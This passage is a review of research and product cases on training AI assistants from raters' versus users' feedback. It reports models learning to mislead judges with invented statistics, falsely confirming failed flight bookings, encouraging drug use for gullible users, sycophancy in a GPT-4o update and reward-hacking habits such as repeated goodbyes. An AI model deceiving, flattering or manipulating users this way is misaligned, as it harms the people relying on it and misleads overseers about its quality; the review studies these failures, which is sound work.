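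Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had tried a related filter, leaving out raters who agreed less with others, and it didn't help their reward model. But a rater with unusual, settled tastes can disagree with other raters and still answer consistently. His choices are also the most informative about users who share his tastes, so asking the same person the same question twice is the better check for a developer that wants to serve a varied public.

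Even that check does not detect the problem Coyne raised, of raters who each apply their own idea of "helpful". Each rater can be perfectly consistent, so a developer would have to ask them what they took the word to mean.

### What users know and what raters can be held to

If users are the best judges of replies to their own messages, a developer could ask them directly. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies side by side and asks which she prefers. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that she is well placed to judge but has no reason to choose carefully. She may click the reply on the left just to get back to her work.

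A developer can check a paid rater with hidden test questions or repeated pairs, and it can stop paying him. Stiennon and colleagues also included a familiar kind of comparison in most batches to see whether raters' standards changed gradually, and the results stayed roughly constant. Cai and Li argue that such checks don't suit users, because a company can't choose what users ask and can hardly require them to judge the same replies again. Even for paid raters, the checks only establish that a rater is careful and consistent, not that he has correctly guessed what the user wanted.

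Cai and Li propose a way to find careless users without any test questions. The company produces the two replies with different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's reply more often, while careless users will pick each about equally:

chance of picking the stronger model = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (clicking at random) to 1 (fully attentive). If μ is 74%, a user with an η of 0.2 picks the stronger model about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a user who clicks at random.

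The method needs many clicks from each person. A user who chooses at random has about a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times out of ten, so ten comparisons can't reliably separate careless users from attentive ones. Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. Training only on the 80% who seemed most attentive raised the finished model's win rate over its starting point by a further one to six percentage points. They generated attentive choices with a reward model and careless ones with random numbers, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how careless real users are.

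The simulation also used one reward model for all attentive users, so they all had the same taste. Real users differ, and the formula can't distinguish unusual taste from carelessness. Suppose the baker reads every reply closely but likes short, blunt answers, and so prefers the stronger model only 55% of the time. The method would estimate her attentiveness at about 0.2 and might discard her choices. Cai and Li recognise that different combinations of taste and attentiveness can produce the same clicks, and suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account.

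Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts. The company would then decide which users to trust partly by how closely their choices follow the pattern its own experts set, much as OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters.

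## Experiments that change whose feedback a model receives

Researchers can measure how far raters and users agree, but they have to train models to find out how learning from one group instead of another affects an assistant. The simplest design keeps the model and the questions the same and changes only who gives the feedback.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) varied the political makeup of the simulated audience giving a model feedback. They trained two copies of the model on the same survey questions with the same candidate answers. One copy got feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse mix. The audience's preferences came from American survey data. They then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the two parties differ widely.

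Copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers to 40.9% of these questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. Some of this disagreement could be chance, because the researchers never trained two copies on the same audience to see how much they would differ anyway. But in all five runs for each model, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average, which is hard to explain by chance.

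Whose feedback a model receives affects its answers, but the size of the effect depends on how the developer trains it. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on fewer than 4% of questions. In a single run with an even smaller model, the difference fell from 31.9% to 3.8% when both copies learned from the whole population instead of their own audiences. The 90/10 split was chosen as a stress test and doesn't estimate any real assistant's audience.

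These survey questions ask for opinions, so neither audience could be wrong about the answer, whereas the experiments on raters and users mostly concern cases where the person giving feedback can be wrong.

### Raters with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on raters. The experiment is now dated, because its models were small even for 2024 and a later replication overturned part of the result.

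Wen and colleagues suspected that training for approval could make a model better at seeming right without making it right more often. They chose two tasks where a computer could check whether the model was right. In the first, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. In the second, it wrote a short program.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. The first reward model imitated people who had judged answers and arguments of this kind. The second learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote for the better of two replies, so its judges were closer to users than to raters. There were too few human judgements to train the programming model on. The researchers had noticed that people typically tried only two or three simple tests on a program,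 so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

They then hired 35 people from Upwork to judge the answers about the stories and 10 students to judge the programs. The Upwork readers had three minutes per answer, with the story in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

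| What the model trained on | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

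Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same problems each time.

The judges spent the full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't making less effort. Training had made the answers harder to fault. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which is easy to catch. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented statistics sounded authoritative. The trained model's programs were more tangled, so the students gave up on reading them and relied on a few tests of their own. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed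 58.3% of the full set.

A rater's approval now gives the user little evidence that such an answer is correct. If half of a model's answers are wrong and raters approve 70% of the right ones (both figures are invented), then approving 41% of the wrong ones means that 37% of all approved answers are wrong. If raters approve 65% of the wrong ones, nearly half of all approved answers are wrong. The user may also be in a worse position to judge an answer than the rater, who had the story open and was offered a bonus for judging correctly.

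### The replication

Wen and colleagues stressed that all this happened under ordinary training, with no attempt to produce a misleading model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

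The cause was in the code, which cut each story off so early that an estimated 86% to 88% of the shortened versions didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't reward the model for being right. As a result, the model could learn only to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended partly on the older model or the way it was prompted.

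The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long article. The second point fairly describes hurried raters, but the paper hadn't mentioned that texts were cut or that the story was withheld, and readers had assumed its setup was normal.

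The replication covers only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and it didn't repeat the human study. The programming result still stands, but it is in some doubt because the code also cut off around a third of the programming problems. Chandna and colleagues think the underlying risk is plausible but that the reported effects are probably much too large.

Together, the two studies suggest that a model gains most from persuasion when its scorer can't check the answer and the model can't find the correct one. When the scorer can check, a correct answer can score higher than a persuasive one. The baker's request involves both situations. Her plan includes the rent and the forecast revenue, so a careful rater or a better reward model could compare them. But she didn't say whether she has signed the lease, and no fix to the code would supply that information.

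Later work tends to support Wen and colleagues' original concern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in a shopping task. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. The paper calls the ratings "user satisfaction", although they came from an evaluator, which obscures the difference between an evaluator's approval and a user's.

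### Users who reward what harms them

If raters know too little about the user, a developer might ask users instead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could go wrong. (Micah Carroll also worked on the replication above.)

The researchers had a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, hold many short conversations with users simulated by another language model. The simulated users rated the replies, and the researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, treating those ratings as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model to make the highly rated replies more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which suits this data because it needs only a judgment of a single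 reply, while ordinary RLHF needs two replies to compare.

Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds. In one, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model came to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model stopped mentioning the drawbacks. In a third, it came to agree with users' politics, however extreme. In the fourth, which resembled therapy, it encouraged people who wanted to return to drugs or violence.

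At first every simulated user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic because many people who ask for help with an addiction would be appalled by it. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others sensible advice.

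Each conversation came with some background about the user, which let the model distinguish gameable users from the others. The gameable users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Training made encouraging replies more likely only after such descriptions. The researchers found that this also happened when the descriptions of the two groups differed in ways unrelated to gullibility.

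Giving gameable users different answers wins a model more approval only if it can identify them accurately enough. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, meaning they approve only of encouragement, and the other 98% approve only of sensible advice. A model that gives everyone sensible advice pleases 98% of users, and one that can tell the groups apart pleases everybody. If all the gameable users show some cue and 1% of the others show it too, about two thirds of the people with the cue are gameable, so encouraging them still wins more approval than it loses. If 5% of the others show it, only 29% of the people with the cue are gameable, and encouraging them loses more approval than it wins. The researchers wrote the two groups' backgrounds to differ, so their cue was probably much more reliable than anything in a real user's messages. However, a real assistant may remember months of conversation,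 which could help it tell users apart.

Using hired raters largely avoids this danger. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, describe themselves when they ask for help. Raters can also reveal something about themselves if they write the prompts, as they did in Anthropic's early arrangement.

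### Safeguards that partly worked

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix in standard safety examples, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The second was to have another AI model remove conversations it judged harmful before they were used for training. This helped in some settings, but the model being trained could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that were not removed.

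In the booking setting, the filter mostly stopped the false confirmations, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behavior was less obvious, because a user would eventually discover a missing ticket but might never find out why the assistant had sounded so doubtful about the trip.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, as expected if nearly everyone gets good advice. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That is worrying, although written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

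No real people took part in these experiments, and involving them would have been hard to justify. The simulation shows that if some users reward harmful replies and the conversation contains clues to who they are, a simple training method can teach a model to identify them, even if the model has already had safety training. This also worked with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The simulation can't show how many such users exist, how often they press the thumbs-up, or how clearly they stand out. In the advice setting, a user who took the harmful action then had a good experience and rated the assistant accordingly, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Evidence about real users' ratings has to come from products, and some of that evidence is also cautionary. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers found models of user reactions unsuitable as a direct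 training target.

### What a user's complaint adds

A user who replies "you ignored the rent" tells the assistant much more than a thumbs-down would. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measures how much such remarks help.

The researchers collected complaints and corrections from real conversations between people and chatbots. An AI model then removed the ones that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request for a vegan version from a user who had asked only for a pasta recipe. About 48% remained, and they used 1,000 of these. For each one, a model revised the criticised response twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. Another model, which could see the comment, judged whether each revision had fixed the problem.

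| Model doing the revision | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with it | How often a judge preferred the only revision that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, the smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column is surprising. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the cases where the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem and the other hadn't, 215 for the larger model and 274 for the smaller. They showed both revisions to a strong AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with the original request but not the user's complaint. For the larger model, the judge chose the repaired response only about a third of the time, and otherwise chose the unrepaired one or called a tie.

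Suppose the baker replies that the advice about her lease has the wrong figures, because the assistant read her monthly rent as yearly. One revision corrects the figures, while another keeps the mistake but adds headings and a tidier summary. A judge who also misses the mistake will compare the two on clarity and polish, and may well choose the second. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classified the changes and found something similar. Revisions made with a comment contained more corrections of content, and those made without one leaned more toward style.

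Private taste does not fully explain this result, because the researchers had removed most of the complaints that only one user would make. An outsider could in principle have seen many of the remaining problems. To test this, the team also planted errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly in mathematics and code, for instance by swapping cause and effect. When the judge compared the original answer with the damaged one, it was right more than 96% of the time. But when it compared two full revisions by the larger model, only one of which had repaired the damage, it was right 54.6% of the time. The error could be found in both tests, but a full revision also changes many other things, which can distract the judge.

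Judges also tended to fail where the revising model had failed. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the problem unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's comment. An AI grader may be least reliable where users' comments would help it most. An earlier study, which used a reward model to compare revisions, found that users' comments were too noisy to be much use. This weakness in AI graders could explain that finding, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues set out to challenge.

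The real-conversation figures are weaker evidence than the planted-error figures, even though the users in the planted-error part were imaginary. A revision that has seen the complaint has an obvious advantage in a test of whether it answers the complaint. Human checkers also agreed only weakly with the AI model's verdicts on what counted as fixed, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. If some of the "fixed" responses weren't really fixed, the judge had fewer real improvements to miss. The judge was an AI model throughout, so a human rater might do better or worse. The study also didn't retrain a model, so it shows how a comment can improve one answer but not whether it would change an assistant's habits.

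### From comments to training

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, trained a model on comments about responses and compared two styles of comment. During training, the model sees each comment with the response that received it, and so learns which kinds of response go with which kinds of comment. When someone later uses the model, the system puts a favourable comment before the question, and the model writes a response to match.

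GPT-5-nano wrote feedback in two styles. The "real-world user" comments were casual and vague, such as being satisfied with a result that looked right, while the "professional reviewer" comments were precise about correctness and reasoning. The starting model averaged 27.0% on five sets of mathematics problems. Training with reviewer-style comments raised the average to 35.3%, and training with user-style comments raised it to 32.8%, about 70% of the reviewer-style gain.

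This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use the huge supply of casual feedback, but it is weak evidence about whose judgement is better, because the experiment compares two ways of expressing a judgement. One model wrote both comments, so the "user" knew nothing that the "reviewer" didn't. A mathematics problem also has the same answer whoever asks.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used real users' messages from more than a million ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. About 27% of the users' messages were second attempts that included some feedback, and only 1.25% were praise. Satisfied users mostly leave or ask something else, so a developer who learns from messages hears mainly about failures.

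In the first of two methods, a model rewrote a response in light of the user's complaint, and training favoured the rewrite over the original. The control used responses rewritten from scratch, without the complaint. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, read each test user's past conversations and decided whether that user would prefer the trained model's response to ChatGPT's original. The model trained on rewrites that used the complaint won 54.9% of these comparisons, and the control won 47.3%. The second method scored responses using a summary of the user's habits. The model trained this way won 51.3%, compared with 47.9% for one trained without the summary.

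These modest gains make sense given how varied the users were. In a sample of 5,000, half wanted full and informative answers while 36% wanted short ones, so a single standard would disappoint one group or the other. In a human study, ten people preferred the two new models to the starting model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. However, those ten people were themselves third-party judges, not the users whose words had trained the models.

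Outside judgement also entered earlier, when Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard rewrites that scored below the original and other low-quality data. The first method gained 23.4 points over the starting model in the user test with this filtering, but only 2.5 without it. A filter is reasonable because some users give bad or malicious feedback, but it means that a user's complaint counts only if a model trained on other people's preferences rates the rewrite as better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could discard some real corrections, especially ones that don't improve the style.

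To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had a Llama model write new assistant replies to fit around them. As a result, the users' complaints in the data follow replies that those users never saw.

### Learning from the next message alone

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, removed the separate judge. Their method relies on the fact that a model often knows how to improve a response once it has read the user's reaction. After the user replies, the system asks the same model how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier response if it had known what the user was about to say. For each word, the training signal is:

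signal = log (probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only a yes or a no, gets a whole sentence, and complains. If the model first gave an unnecessary word a 20% chance, and would give it 2% after reading the complaint, the signal for that word is log(0.02/0.2), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly the same and training changes almost nothing.

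Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every main test after training on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Training on randomly chosen conversations still improved instruction following a little, but it lowered the larger model's score on the hard prompts by 0.6 points.

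The method can also fit a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the adapted model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method pushes a model toward whatever its current user would reward. Of the methods here, this is the closest to Christiano's agent that serves the person who approves, although it learns from her immediate reaction rather than from what she would think after a few hours.

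This method also has the least protection against the problem Williams and colleagues found. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to make the model behave badly. A user who complains whenever the assistant mentions a risk would teach it to stop mentioning risks. The baker might do this without meaning any harm, because the talk about rent is making her miserable.

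### The satisfied rater and the satisfied user

Unlike the rater in Wen and colleagues' experiment, who approves a wrong answer but never has to use it, the simulated user in Williams and colleagues' experiment bears the consequences of the harmful answer she approves. This doesn't protect her, because she gives her approval before the consequences arrive.

Changing whose feedback a model receives tends to replace one problem with another. Users know facts that outside raters lack, but they also reveal what kind of person the model has to please. It is harder for the model to tailor its answers to an outside rater, who may nevertheless reject a correction that only the user knew to request. Having an outsider filter users' feedback reduces the harm from users, but reintroduces some of the errors that come from not knowing what the user knows.

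Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed when the judge gives feedback rather than who the judge is. In their main setting, a chatbot helped a simulated shopper choose among three products whose details only the chatbot could see. The shopper rated the chatbot either immediately or after learning something about how the purchase turned out. The researchers also scored the purchase itself. Buying nothing scored 0, buying something that lacked a required feature scored −1, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable option.

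With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, but none did. With delayed ratings, satisfaction and value rose together, and the chatbot said that no product matched the request. Shoppers giving immediate ratings didn't yet know what they had bought, just as nearly everyone who has just received advice doesn't yet know how it will turn out.

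Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes cruel, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. The simulated outcomes didn't depend on the chatbot's claims about a product, so overselling gave it no advantage. Most of the evidence comes from simulated shoppers, though an online study with real participants also found better purchases and higher satisfaction. Shopping is a fairly easy case, because a television either has a given feature or doesn't. Before anyone rated the advice given to the baker, a simulated first year could show the rent using up her revenue. The simulation would still need her savings and lease terms, and she might decide that a year of running the shop had been worth the money.

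## Products that added users' reactions to raters' judgements

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that a user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

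One of the changes behind the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### How the update got through

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. This update added more user feedback, better memory of past chats and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

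It doesn't describe that primary signal, but some invented numbers show how an extra reward can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward puts the baker's blunt reply A ahead of the encouraging reply B by 0.3, while a reward based on thumbs puts B ahead by 0.5. If the primary reward counts for 60% of the total and the thumbs for 40%, A's lead is:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.02

B is now slightly ahead, although A's lead on the primary reward is unchanged. Training can turn a small lead into a large one. If the thumbs counted for only 20%, A would still lead by 0.14.

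The new model's results looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day.

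The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone and tries out each new version by hand. Its members thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy, but its release process included no test for it, so the team's only evidence against the favourable numbers was its own impression. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it.

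In this case, the judgements of OpenAI's staff, who applied the company's rules, were closer to what users would want on reflection than the users' clicks were. Many users objected as soon as the update reached everyone. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each chat, and on Monday it started restoring the earlier version.

People liked HH in the test but hated it in public, which is a little odd. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, and an average can easily hide a minority's strong dislike. People may also enjoy flattery at first but find it annoying after many repetitions. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

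### Whether the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer judgement from teams inside the company, who examined what went into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Neither account isolates the cause. Doing so would require comparing two versions of the model that differed only in the thumbs reward, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. The March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic and annoying. The new thumbs reward arrived only in April, so it can't explain the March version's flattery, although OpenAI may have used thumbs clicks in other ways before.

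OpenAI kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had forced the company to remove the most obvious flattery, but for months afterwards hundreds of millions of people used a model that OpenAI itself still considered too flattering.

### Who interprets the feedback

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to let users choose among several personalities. In a longer account that followed, it promised to test for sycophancy, offer an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI also said that bad behaviour of this kind could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

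In the same account, OpenAI says of user feedback that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". That is fair, since the company could have replied that users had chosen the result with their clicks. On this view, users' clicks are evidence, in Coyne's sense, and OpenAI keeps the authority. In Christiano's design Hugh can correct Arthur directly, whereas ChatGPT's users could correct OpenAI only by complaining loudly and in large numbers.

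The company that interprets users' feedback also has an interest in what it concludes. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits probably do often show that, but people had also come back more often to HH.

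### A heart as a reward

Meta used its assistant, Meta AI, to run the kind of comparison that the GPT-4o episode lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model, changing only the weight they gave to one user signal. They argue that ordinary RLHF optimises "proxy preferences defined by researchers", and that a company should learn from the people who use its product.

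The signal was the "love" reaction, a heart that a user can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers collected a million replies, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so the data didn't distinguish a delighted user who hadn't reacted from an annoyed one.

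Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it predicted whether new users would stay. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. So although the hearts came from users, the company's interest in retention influenced its choice of that reaction over others.

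Meta also trained the model to score well on two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which were trained on expert raters' judgements. These had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Meta then gave each version to randomly chosen users, who sent it at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
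|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is clear, but it amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% rise is less certain. Its margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%, and that range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one enthusiastic user may give many hearts.

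The last column of the table reflects users' habit of often giving a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, so the model learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said it turn after turn to people who hadn't finished, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Replies also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

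The helpfulness score predicts raters' approval, so its fall in this experiment measures a trade-off between pleasing raters and pleasing users. The fall can't by itself show that the raters were right, and if Han and colleagues' criticism of raters is correct, some of the loss may not matter to users. But the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the assistant for properly refusing a request. Han and colleagues say that using it alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. They tried to filter the bias against refusals out of the users' data, with little success, and then relied on the raters' safety model to correct it.

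A company can, however, use predicted hearts to forecast users' reactions to a model quite accurately before releasing it. Across ten earlier models that Meta hadn't trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The problems began when Meta trained a model to maximise the predicted score.

### Raters who ranked replies by engagement

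*CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward in training came from a preference model trained on paid raters' choices. Meta gave a supporting role to models that predicted users' reactions, such as whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, because it found the users' data noisy even after heavy filtering.

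The raters read the character's description and the conversation so far, or chatted with the character themselves, and picked the more *engaging* reply, meaning the one more likely to hold someone's interest. They should therefore have marked down a reply they thought was wise but dull. Meta's stated goal was to increase the "breadth" of engagement (how regularly people use the product) and its "depth" (how much those people use it). It couldn't train on these figures directly, since they emerge only from many people's behaviour over days, so it used the raters' choices instead.

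Meta's aim was to raise engagement, and seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch did so in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Part of the increase came from adding pictures on request rather than from better replies, and in one test the pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. Users also benefited, because raters marked and rewrote replies that were out of character. As a result, the share of test replies in which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth.

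### What version 12 was trained to do

The exception was version 12, released in November 2024. Breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Meta's preference model had predicted a large improvement, rating version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users.

| Version | Win rate on users' prompts | Win rate on internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
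|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Meta concluded that it had pushed the model into a region where the reward model's scores were unreliable, and set a limit of 65% for later win rates. Its figures don't support that limit very well, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it and did very well with users. Version 12 stands out more because its win rate was high on prompts from the public but low on prompts from internal testers, and that gap is a better warning sign than a high score alone.

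The 70.7% is a prediction of which replies *raters*, not users, would find more engaging, though the conversations came from users. It is less clear whether version 12 also trained directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* gives "failure of the V12 experiment" as one reason for no longer using user signals that way, which implies that version 12 did. But its account of the failure mentions only overfitting to the reward model and doesn't list what went into the reward. Version 12 most likely optimised a mixture of raters' preferences and predicted user reactions. If so, its failure doesn't show which of the two was at fault.

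The case against training directly on users' reactions is better supported by four biases that Meta found in them:

- Users tended not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, but did give one to the concrete answer that followed. A model of thumbs-up therefore undervalued the question that had made the answer possible.
- They often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the assistant was thanking them or wishing them good night. This is the same habit that taught Meta AI to say goodbye.
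- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a very different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making pictures. The reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.
- A user who was already in a good mood from earlier replies might reward a mediocre one.

Meta now uses predicted user reactions in a more limited way. The system writes several replies to a prompt and uses the predictions to help rank them when selecting examples for the model to imitate. A mistaken prediction can still do harm, but training doesn't repeatedly search for replies that exploit the mistake.

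Another of Meta's experiments shows why it is risky to infer from an assistant's habits whom it has learned to please. The engineers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the scores. Over 120 steps of training, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the assistant was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

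### Code that the programmer keeps

Coding assistants collect a more practical kind of reaction, which is whether programmers use their suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. The tool handles more than 400 million requests a day, more than any company could pay raters to judge.

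GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, such as a closing bracket, which people readily accept. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, since programmers often accept a suggestion and then delete it.

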